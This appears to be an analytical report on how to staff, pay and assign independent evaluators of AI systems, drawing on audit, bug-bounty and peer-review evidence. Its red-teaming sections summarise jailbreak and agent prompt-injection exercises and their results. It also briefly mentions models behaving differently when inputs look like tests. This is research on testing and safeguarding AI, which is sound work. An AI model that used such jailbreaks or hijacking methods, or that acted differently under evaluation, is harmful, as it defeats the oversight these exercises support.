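Inspectors reported more favourably when the party they were judging had hired or paid them, both in Gujarat and in the supply-chain data. The accounting experiment and the credit ratings are evidence of the same bias, and they resemble AI assessment more closely in one respect, because there was no agreed right answer when the auditors and agencies made their judgements. AI evaluators would probably show this bias too. Yet most current US proposals for independent verification organisations (bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems) would let developers choose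 and pay their own checkers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to AI evaluation, because pollution has a true value that a second team can measure. Some AI tests are almost as easy to check. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 500 requests for help with hacking, someone else can send the same requests to the same version and count the refusals. But no comparable check exists for the claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question, and to hold off on some requirements until better methods arrive.

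Random assignment doesn't need a true value to check against, so it is the part of the reform that should transfer best. Re-measurement works less well when the right answer is unclear. The freelancer in the earlier example started to be frank once her chance of exposure passed 12%. Repeating 20% of assessments would be enough if the repeats always exposed softening. If they exposed it only half the time, her chance of exposure would be 10%, and she would still gain by softening.

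Paying evaluators for accuracy could do harm. An evaluator who had reported METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 in good faith, before METR roughly halved it, would have lost money under the Gujarat formula. She might then learn to guess what the checkers will say, which would make her errors more like theirs.

The other big difference is that a Gujarat factory that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity, whereas AI developers can usually refuse to give outsiders access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers withholding details of their models and allowing very little time for testing. Even an evaluator whom the developer didn't choose could be given only a week for testing and the wrong version of the model.

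Even with those penalties, about 30% of the Gujarat factories filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or didn't think the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories in the ordinary system were choosing not to file. A voluntary scheme for AI could likewise miss the most dangerous developers. Factories also knew the date of each audit and could run their pollution-control equipment that day. This problem may be worse with AI, because a model might behave differently when its inputs look like a test, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

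The evidence on repeat visits suggests that long placements inside a developer are slightly risky, and a large pool could rotate people more easily than a small firm can. But a 4% drop in reported violations is worth accepting if the evaluator needs months to understand the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is hard, as in financial auditing. Understanding how a leading AI company trains and monitors its models is probably at least as hard. A pool could keep random assignment and still let each evaluator stay long enough to become useful.

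## What pay does: bug bounties, volunteers and working conditions

The people running an evaluator pool have to decide how much to pay evaluators, what to pay them for and who should provide the money. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Google's bug bounties for security flaws. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade with little change. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the bugs submitted in the 18 months before the increase with those submitted in the six months after it. They all worked at Google Research, which gave them access to internal records of 957 bugs from 487 people.

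### What Google got for a bigger reward

Google's reviewers grade each bug by tier, meaning the importance of the affected system, and by the severity of the attack. They also mark some reports as high merit for exceptionally good work. Google raised rewards most for the top tier, which covers systems where a flaw could have global impact, and didn't change them for the bottom tier.

Wang and colleagues measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs found each month divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google actually paid for them. An elasticity of 1 means that bugs rise in proportion to pay. High-merit bugs rose by 211%, from 1.5 to about 4.7 a month, while the average reward for them rose by 157%, which gives an elasticity of 1.34 (211 divided by 157).

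| Type of bug (the types overlap) | Extra bugs a month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| All bugs | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |

The top-tier figure rests on very few bugs. The published percentages imply that hunters found only about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after. A few more or fewer in the earlier period would change the elasticity a lot, which is why the interval is so wide. Even at the interval's lower end, top-tier bugs would have risen more than twice as fast as pay. For high-merit bugs, the data don't show whether the number found rose faster or slower than pay.

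Wang and colleagues think hunters may already have been finding most of the easy bugs they could, but had room to spend more effort on hard ones. Hunters probably shifted some of that effort from less important systems, since the share of bugs in the second-lowest tier fell by about half.

Google's average payment per bug rose from about $1,500 to $4,200, and its monthly bill rose from roughly $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase of 13 bugs a month, each extra bug cost about $11,500. This is more than the average payment because Google also paid more for bugs it would have received anyway.

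The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were very productive. Researchers who had already hunted bugs for Google also found more top-tier ones. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional researchers, who treat bounties as a major source of income, from incidental ones, who hunt as a hobby or come across a flaw while using a product. An incidental researcher needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but tripling the reward won't help her come across more flaws. This explanation is an interpretation, since nobody asked the researchers why they took part. If it is right, an AI developer that raises its bounties will attract a few more professional researchers, but will need another way to recruit people such as pharmacists and fraud investigators.

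A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of higher rewards from that of other changes at about the same time. In October 2024, Google launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products, which brought extra publicity. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs, the rise in the total disappeared, although top-tier and high-merit bugs still increased. Two other Google programmes that hadn't raised their rewards saw no significant increase, which makes a general trend less likely. But they cover different software, and new code in the main programme could have contained more bugs. Google's reviewers, who decide which reports have high merit, could also have become more generous.

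The records don't show whether Google's engineers would have found the same bugs without outside help, which Wang and colleagues call a major open question. The records also stop at the end of 2024, before AI tools changed how people hunt for bugs and machine-written reports flooded many programmes, so the elasticities could be quite different now.

AI companies have copied the bounty model. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programmes at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic's safety bounty is invitation-only. Google could tell hunters in advance what a top-tier security bug was, but *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that AI flaws are harder to classify, partly because the same input may cause a failure on one attempt and not on the next. Hunters have less reason to respond to a bigger reward if they can't predict whether a company will accept their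 reports.

### Whether pay drives out goodwill

People who help for free may lose interest once money is involved, because what used to be a favour starts to look like badly paid work. That would be a problem for a pool that mixes freelancers with volunteers. No one has tested this on AI evaluators, but several journals have tried paying peer reviewers, who also do skilled assessment and are traditionally unpaid.

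In the best of these trials, *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. One had six weeks to send in a report, one had four weeks, one had four weeks and a $100 reward for meeting the deadline, and one learned that the journal would publish how long each referee took. The reward cut the median review time by eight days. After the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had the same deadline without pay, so the money doesn't seem to have reduced their goodwill. The reward also had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were. Tenured professors responded less than others to cash and more to having their review times published.

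A newer trial at a medical journal found a smaller effect. Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 and nothing. About 50% of the paid invitations led to a finished review, compared with 42% of the unpaid ones, and the paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. Editors saw no difference in quality. Most reviewers who took the money would have done the review anyway, so the journal paid roughly $1,650 for each additional review. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference summary of the trial, Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

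The journal *Biology Open* built something close to an evaluator pool by signing up reviewers in advance and paying them £220 per manuscript, but only if the review was good and arrived on time. In 2025, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*, these reviewers accepted 67% of invitations, compared with 23% under the ordinary system. Authors waited an average of 5.5 working days for a first decision instead of 37.7.

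Money is only part of the explanation, because the reviewers in the pool had already agreed to work fast. Manuscripts also weren't assigned at random. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that some went through the ordinary system because nobody in the pool had the right expertise, and reviewers for those papers may have been harder to find. Gorelick edits the journal and designed the scheme, and the editors who judged the quality of the reviews apparently knew which ones were paid for.

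In a pilot the year before, the journal had also tried a retainer of £600 a quarter for reviewing up to three manuscripts (EASE, *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?*, 2025). This comes to £200 per manuscript if the editors send three, but £300 if they send two. Gorelick and Clark (2025), in *Fast & Fair peer review*, concluded that paying per manuscript was better value. The same would probably be true for a pool of AI evaluators, unless it had steady work or needed people on call for a sudden release.

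The pilot cost over £50,000 for about 20 manuscripts, though much of that presumably went on setup. *Biology Open* may also have benefited from paying when most of its competitors didn't. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) doubts that payment would work as well across the whole system, and AI developers competing for the same few biosecurity experts could have the same difficulty.

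### What bounty hunters want

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 56 bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Money was the most important benefit, but learning came close behind. The researchers gave each factor a score such that, if two factors score a and b, the chance that a hunter rates the first above the second is

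a / (a + b)

As a motivation for bug bounty hunters, money scored 0.191, learning 0.170 and helping others 0.062. By these scores, a hunter has only about a 53% chance of caring more about money than about learning, but about a 75% chance of caring more about money than about helping others. Reputation scored near the bottom, which is surprising given how many bounty platforms publish rankings.

Few of these people made a living from bounties. Of the 115 respondents in the larger survey who reported their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000, and 33 of those earned less than $1,000. Twelve earned $75,000 or more. Over half spent less than ten hours a week on bounty work, so many presumably had another job or were studying.

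The bug bounty hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues complained most about companies that reply slowly or not at all, and about rewards lower than expected. Irregular income and fear of burnout mattered less to them, but the survey probably understates both. It recruited mostly among people who had published a successful report, so it would have missed those who found nothing and gave up. Seven of the interviewees wanted companies to pay for effort as well as results.

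A pool recruited only through bounties would also have a narrow range of backgrounds. In the larger survey, 147 of the 159 hunters were men and 124 were under 30. They might be very good at breaking into a system but not notice when a chatbot gives bad advice about the menopause.

### The strain of red teaming

Much less is known about the people who red-team AI models for a living. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes companies outsourcing this work to data-labour firms, often overseas, where workers have less job security and fewer legal protections. Some experts receive free use of a model or the prospect of a job instead of money. Confidentiality agreements have stopped workers in similar jobs from speaking publicly about their conditions, and a red teamer who has signed one may be unable to warn others about a bad client.

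The work itself can be upsetting. A red teamer trying to elicit harmful answers may have to pretend to be a child abuser, think of what such a person would ask, and read the model's answer closely enough to judge how harmful it is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can be harder on people than content moderation, where workers review disturbing material but don't help to create it. It cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The participants knew she wasn't real but showed signs of stress even when she communicated only by text. They showed more stress when they could see and hear her.

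Some red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but the crowdworkers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about their tasks. Anthropic had consulted specialists on how to protect them, which may have helped. None of this shows how common serious harm is, and Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there has been little research on it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Over half had been doing it for less than a year, so any damage that builds up slowly would be hard to see among them.

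Organisers can warn people about what they will see, let them choose their topics and encourage breaks. Offering therapy is not enough if people are afraid to use it. At a large red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help and not ask for it, and a freelancer who worries about getting her next contract has an extra reason to keep quiet.

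Paying by bounty could make the strain worse. Bounties usually go to the first person who reports a flaw, so a hunter who stops for a week because the material is giving her nightmares may lose the reward to someone who kept working. If she were paid by the hour, she would lose a week's pay at most, and an employer could pay her for the break.

### Whether volunteers are giving away their work

At the DEF CON event, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading chatbots produce harmful content. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such events can become exploitative when they ask people from marginalised groups to draw on their own experience of discrimination. Suppose a deaf volunteer spends an afternoon showing a company that its chatbot gives insulting answers about deaf people. The company gets a better product, but she may never hear whether it fixed the problem. In *Red-Teaming in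 the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied three public events and asked whether the public was "a resource being used". They also object that volunteers test systems companies have already built and have no say in their design.

Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the DEF CON event, has argued that tests for problems such as racism and sexism need people from diverse backgrounds, whom company teams often lack. The organisers removed technical barriers so people who couldn't program, including children, could take part. Singh and colleagues say these events teach the public how AI models fail. Experienced bounty hunters value learning almost as much as money, so many volunteers probably think an afternoon with the models is a fair exchange for their unpaid work.

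But Chowdhury's argument for inviting these people would apply equally if the organisers paid them. Unlike someone who comes out of curiosity, a person whom the organisers seek out because of what she has suffered is supplying expertise. A company that would pay a chemist for a day's advice should pay her too.

### Matching the pay to the task

Bounties suit flaws that are serious, hard to find and easy for someone else to confirm. A good example is a prompt that reliably gets a released model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the developer can check the report by running the prompt again. Google's results suggest putting most of the money into the worst category of flaw rather than raising every reward. The developer would have to define that category beforehand and answer reports quickly, since hunters complain most about slow replies.

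Bounties don't pay for searches that find nothing, so an hourly or fixed fee is better for that work. A fee is also better for judging how much harm a known flaw could do. The peer-review trials suggest that a fee gets more of this work finished, and sooner, without changing its quality. *Biology Open* withheld the fee for poor reviews. If an evaluator pool does the same, someone other than the developer should decide which work is poor, because a developer could refuse to pay evaluators whose conclusions it dislikes.

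Hourly pay also seems best for testing that involves disturbing material, as long as testers can refuse a topic without losing their place in the pool.

Volunteers are most useful for short, varied tests where their own experience gives them an advantage, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice in a dialect that its developers don't speak. They are a poor choice for work that must be done every month. The referee experiment gives some reason to think that if a pool starts paying some members and later stops, they won't work less hard. But it tested academics doing a familiar professional duty, and people who test chatbots for fun at weekends may react differently.

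## Results of public and paid red-teaming exercises

The closest thing so far to an evaluator pool is an event where many people attack AI models for a few hours, days or weeks. The first big one was at DEF CON in 2023. While the organisers were still analysing the data, the White House's *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) declared that the event had shown outside red teaming to be an effective way to identify new risks. Humane Intelligence, a testing nonprofit, later published the full report with co-authors from Google and Cohere, which both build such models. The authors call their analysis independent, but they let the event's partners, including companies, review the report before publication, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

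### Open recruitment in the United States

In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Humane Intelligence recruited the red teamers, and any adult living in the US could join, according to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024). In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for Humane Intelligence, report that 457 people enrolled but don't mention pay.

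The testers worked online and attacked chatbots whose harmless jobs stood in for more serious ones. They tried to make a TV guide reveal plots (standing in for leaks of private or dangerous information), a meal planner suggest food the user couldn't eat, and a travel adviser state falsehoods confidently. Five organisations submitted seven applications for testing, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST's report on the pilot.

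Using harmless stand-ins for dangerous information, such as TV spoilers, made it safe to let almost anyone take part. But any TV viewer can recognise a spoiler, whereas very few people can tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the public can find ways around a safeguard than that the public can judge how dangerous the result is.

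The organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to Arlington, Virginia, for a second round at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. They worked in two teams and attacked four systems whose owners had applied for testing. A developer looking for security experts would probably not have hired one of the testers, who has a humanities doctorate. This tester wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language was often enough to get past the safeguards.

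In two days, around 40 testers found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Outsiders can't check how serious the flaws were or how many the systems' owners already knew about, because the official report never came out. Kennedy and colleagues call the results "scientifically significant" but report few of them.

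The Decoder attributes this to political pressure. The same tester hints at it in *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that the team's report was due in January 2025, when a new US administration took office. Yet NIST had told ARIA participants that it makes its evaluation results public. So testers who don't depend on any developer can still lose control of their findings. These testers would have been in a stronger position if the organisers had agreed beforehand to let them publish after a fixed period, whatever the sponsor wanted.

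### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

ARIA also compared three kinds of testing on the same applications. In one, a fixed list of prompts went to the application. In another, red teamers attacked it, and in the third, ordinary users tried it for its normal purpose. Annotators then read the conversations, while the red teamers and users filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable. It published these example scores for three applications:

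| Kind of testing | Travel adviser | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teamers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each kind of testing gave the worst score to a different application. The fixed prompts revealed few faults in the travel adviser, while volunteers missed many of the meal planner's problems. The fixed prompts for the meal planner asked for a Fourth of July barbecue and then kept adding requirements, including a nut allergy and coeliac disease. Few people planning a real barbecue would have all of those requirements, which may be why ordinary users ran into fewer problems.

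The TV guide's poor score from ordinary users came mainly from their questionnaires, in which they gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness but reported no spoilers. The annotators who read the same conversations did find broken rules, perhaps because refusing to give permitted information also counted as a violation. On rule violations alone, red teamers' conversations scored worse than ordinary users' for all three applications. People trying to break an application apparently find more violations but are less likely to notice that it is unhelpful.

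Users of the travel adviser and the meal planner saw fewer problems than the annotators did. For the meal planner, the users' ratings were 2.03 and the annotators' were 3.56. Users may not notice that a recipe contains something unsuitable, but the two groups also answered different questions, so the difference is weak evidence that lay people miss errors.

All these differences could be partly due to chance. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scoring method doesn't yet measure uncertainty, which makes it better for describing an application than for direct comparisons. NIST also warns against comparing scores across the three applications, since each did a different job. Annotators found it hard to decide what counts as a violation, answering "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they reached that question.

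### Testers from fourteen countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited people for their knowledge of a language and a culture. Its first exercise, in November and December 2024, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asia-Pacific countries, and more than 300 other people took part online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. The six experts from Japan came from universities, research institutes and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024).

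Before testing, the experts in each country chose the three kinds of bias that worried them most. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, two categories that a team in California might not have thought of. The experts then questioned four models in English and their own languages, writing as ordinary users would. For example, one asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people, and the model gave a biased answer.

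In half a day, the experts collected 1,335 biased answers, 86% of which took only one prompt. Because the experts were imitating ordinary users, these results are better evidence about everyday use than most red teaming provides. But the experts were still looking for bias, and IMDA calls its findings indicative.

About 69% of the biased answers came from prompts in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it admits that the testers' language skills affected the figure. The share alone is weak evidence of this, because if the testers had also written 69% of their prompts in regional languages, the models would have given biased answers at the same rate in those languages as in English.

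A second exercise, in January 2026, avoided this problem by counting attempts. More than 80 experts from 14 countries spent three hours trying to extract secret codes from simulated AI applications, using seven puzzles in English and the same seven in their own language. Partner institutes in each country nominated the testers, and the organisers trained them beforehand. The first person to solve a puzzle got the most points, and the top scorers received token prizes.

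IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) divides the attacks into four types. For one type, 53% of attempts in regional languages succeeded, compared with 22% in English. Two other types also worked better in regional languages, one by only a percentage point, while the fourth worked better in English (38% against 26%). The applications therefore seem less secure in regional languages overall. Practice may explain some of the gap, since solving a puzzle in one language probably made it easier to solve in the other.

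The Vietnamese testers solved their easy puzzles within 30 minutes using a weakness they had found in their own language. The same approach was much less effective on applications set up in other languages, such as Malay. To find such weaknesses, a pool of testers therefore needs to include speakers of each language.

Every tester solved at least one puzzle in each language, but only six solved all the puzzles. The organisers banned collaboration and gave each tester different secret codes, so the testers worked more independently than the teams at CAMLIS. However, they had all just received the same training in which attacks to try, which could have given them some of the same blind spots.

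### Anthropic's screened bounty hunters

Anthropic was much more selective when it tested a prototype safeguard, a pair of filters that blocked dangerous questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and evidence of ethical judgement. They included professors, professional red teamers and keen newcomers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

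Anthropic asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a subject. It set ten questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the model answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

No tester got all ten answers. Of the 113 reports the testers submitted, nine contained more than six answers that met a looser standard of detail. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report contained more than five.

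About 183 of the 405 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the filters. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, so most of the testers would have earned more from ordinary paid work.

Anthropic also tracked searches that found nothing, which an ordinary bounty doesn't reveal. It estimated testers' hours from its usage logs and paid them $50 each time they reported their hours in a survey. These records make the failure to find a universal jailbreak much more informative. Suppose one existed and each of the 183 active testers, searching independently, had a 2% chance of finding it. There would be only a 2.5% chance that all of them missed it. If it were so obscure that each tester had a 0.1% chance, the chance that all of them missed it would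 be 83%.

The result also applies only to the prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a commercial product. An improved version refused less than 2%, and it did better when Anthropic tried the testers' old attacks on it. But the testers had not designed those attacks for the improved version, and attacks that targeted it might have worked better.

The testers also found problems that Anthropic hadn't asked about. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a mistake in how the company had set up its filters, which let a little text through after they had flagged it. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, and Sharma and colleagues think the scores greatly overstate how useful the answers would have been to a criminal. Anthropic could recognize this because it had people who understood the science,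 whereas a volunteer event that only counted points would have ranked these reports as its best results.

The published account is reasonably frank for an exercise that the developer designed, graded and wrote up itself. Sharma and colleagues disclosed the high refusal rate, the set-up mistake and the faults in the grading, but readers have to trust that they left nothing out.

### Open competitions with cash prizes

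The largest exercises have been online competitions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025 to test how well AI agents resist attempts to make them do harmful things. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025).

That is less than $3 per success, which makes competitions look far cheaper than Google's bug bounties. But people can use a single flaw to produce hundreds of successes, so the number of different flaws was probably far smaller. Somebody also had to pay to run the models and check the results.

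A separate Gray Swan competition tested whether hidden instructions in emails, websites and other data could hijack AI agents. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Failure rates varied sharply, and the most capable models weren't always the safest. Competitions are especially useful for comparing models because the same crowd attacks each one under the same rules.

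CAISI also reports that when researchers tried successful attacks on other models, attacks that had beaten the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones, but not the other way round. A pool with only a few very skilled evaluators might therefore do best to assign them to the most secure model and then try the attacks they find on the other models.

### How instructions change what testers find

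These exercises all gave people different instructions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. To measure how much the instructions matter, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words.

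They then took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. An AI model wrote nine versions of each set, 45 in total, each naming one of three types of harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest versions named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific named instructions for making a particular poison.

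There were no human participants. The same AI model that rewrote the instructions also followed them, writing 100 attacks for each version and refining them against each of five target models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results, and another AI model judged whether each one had succeeded. The success rates were:

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | One specific harm |
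|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

For autonomy and physical harm, more specific instructions led to fewer successes. One reason may be that a well-guarded model refuses a request that names a notorious poison but answers a vaguer one. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions led to more successes, so no single level of detail works best for all types of harm.

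Attacks written from instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% without examples. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%), and less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones. These findings are less reliable than the ones in the table because Feffer and colleagues didn't vary these features themselves. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five organisations had written the original, so any other difference between the organisations could explain the results.

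Overall, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as which model is tested. This may overstate the importance of focus, since three of the five targets were versions of Mistral, and a leading commercial model was harder to break than any of them overall. A wider range of targets would probably have made the choice of model matter more. The main patterns still held when the commercial model wrote the attacks.

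People may respond to instructions differently from AI models, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research on humans. But *STAR* (2024) found a similar pattern in the topics that human testers covered. Its instructions asked for conversations about gender and race, and those became the most common topics, which they weren't in exercises with broader instructions.

If fifty freelancers all get the same instructions, they may miss the same problems, however different they are. Giving some of them a broad brief and others a specific one could reduce this risk with almost no extra effort. The pool should also publish the instructions with the results, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether testers found no medical errors because there were none or because nobody had asked them to look.

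### From successful attacks to the risk in use

These exercises are good at showing that a flaw exists. If one volunteer gets a chatbot to recommend a fatal dose of a drug, and someone else can repeat it, the developer has a reason to fix the problem even without knowing how common it is. The exercises can also reveal harms the developer's staff hadn't considered, as the bias exercise in Singapore did.

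Red-teaming exercises are much better at finding flaws than at showing how often those flaws will hurt somebody. Suppose that a health chatbot has a million conversations a day, and that 10% of volunteers' attempts to get a dangerous dose out of it succeed. If one in 1,000 daily conversations resembles those attempts, and 10% of those also produce a dangerous dose, the chatbot will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. If only one in 100,000 does, it will give about one. The exercise would produce the same 10% in both cases, so the developer would need data on real conversations to know which case applied.

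A low success rate can also understate the risk of deliberate misuse. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first Gray Swan competition. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk depends on how many people want to cause harm, how persistent they are and what they could do with the answer, and none of these exercises measured those factors.

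A programme like Anthropic's would probably be the most useful to a manager deciding on a release, because it tested a definite claim about a specific system and recorded how hard people had tried. But it covered only ten questions on one subject, and the manager would have to repeat it if the safeguard changed. After its 2024 exercise, IMDA planned to turn the prompts into automated tests for bias, because human red teaming and annotation take many people and a lot of time. A developer could then run those tests on every new version of a model without asking volunteers to repeat the work.

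## How independent forecasting panels have judged AI progress and risk

Red-teaming can show that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, but not how many people would try it or how much more capable next year's models will be. Forecasting panels ask people to estimate such things and later check the estimates against what happened. They are the closest thing to a scored comparison between independent outsiders and people who work in AI, although most of the questions with known answers are about AI progress rather than harm.

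### How a panel works

A panel's organisers write a question with a definite answer, such as whether any AI model will score above 80% on a certain hacking test by 31 December. Each member gives a probability, and some panels then let members read each other's reasons and revise. The organisers usually take the median of the answers. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 95%, the panel's forecast is 20%, and the person who said 95% has no more influence than if she had said 40%.

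Once the answer is known, the organisers can give each person a Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50%, it worsens to 0.25. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. According to Witkowski (2021), meteorologists developed them in the 1950s to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters.

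A prize for the top scorer can undo the incentive to forecast honestly. If everyone believes an event has a 70% chance, someone who says 100% beats the honest forecasters whenever it happens. A pool that pays for accurate forecasts should therefore pay everyone according to their score, not just the winner.

Scores are also hard to compare when forecasters answer different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) raises this problem with a public ranking of human and AI forecasters. The humans answered one set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems have since answered others. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells human forecasts, but the criticism is fair.

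### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. From June to October, participants discussed their forecasts in four stages. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

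By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
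| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each of these as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. The experts did better, but both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have given.

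Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat the simple methods of assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

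The climate questions suggest caution about the experts' lead on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate than superforecasters about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may know more about AI than superforecasters do, or they may simply be optimistic about their own subjects and have been more accurate on AI because it progressed quickly.

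### Todd's comparison

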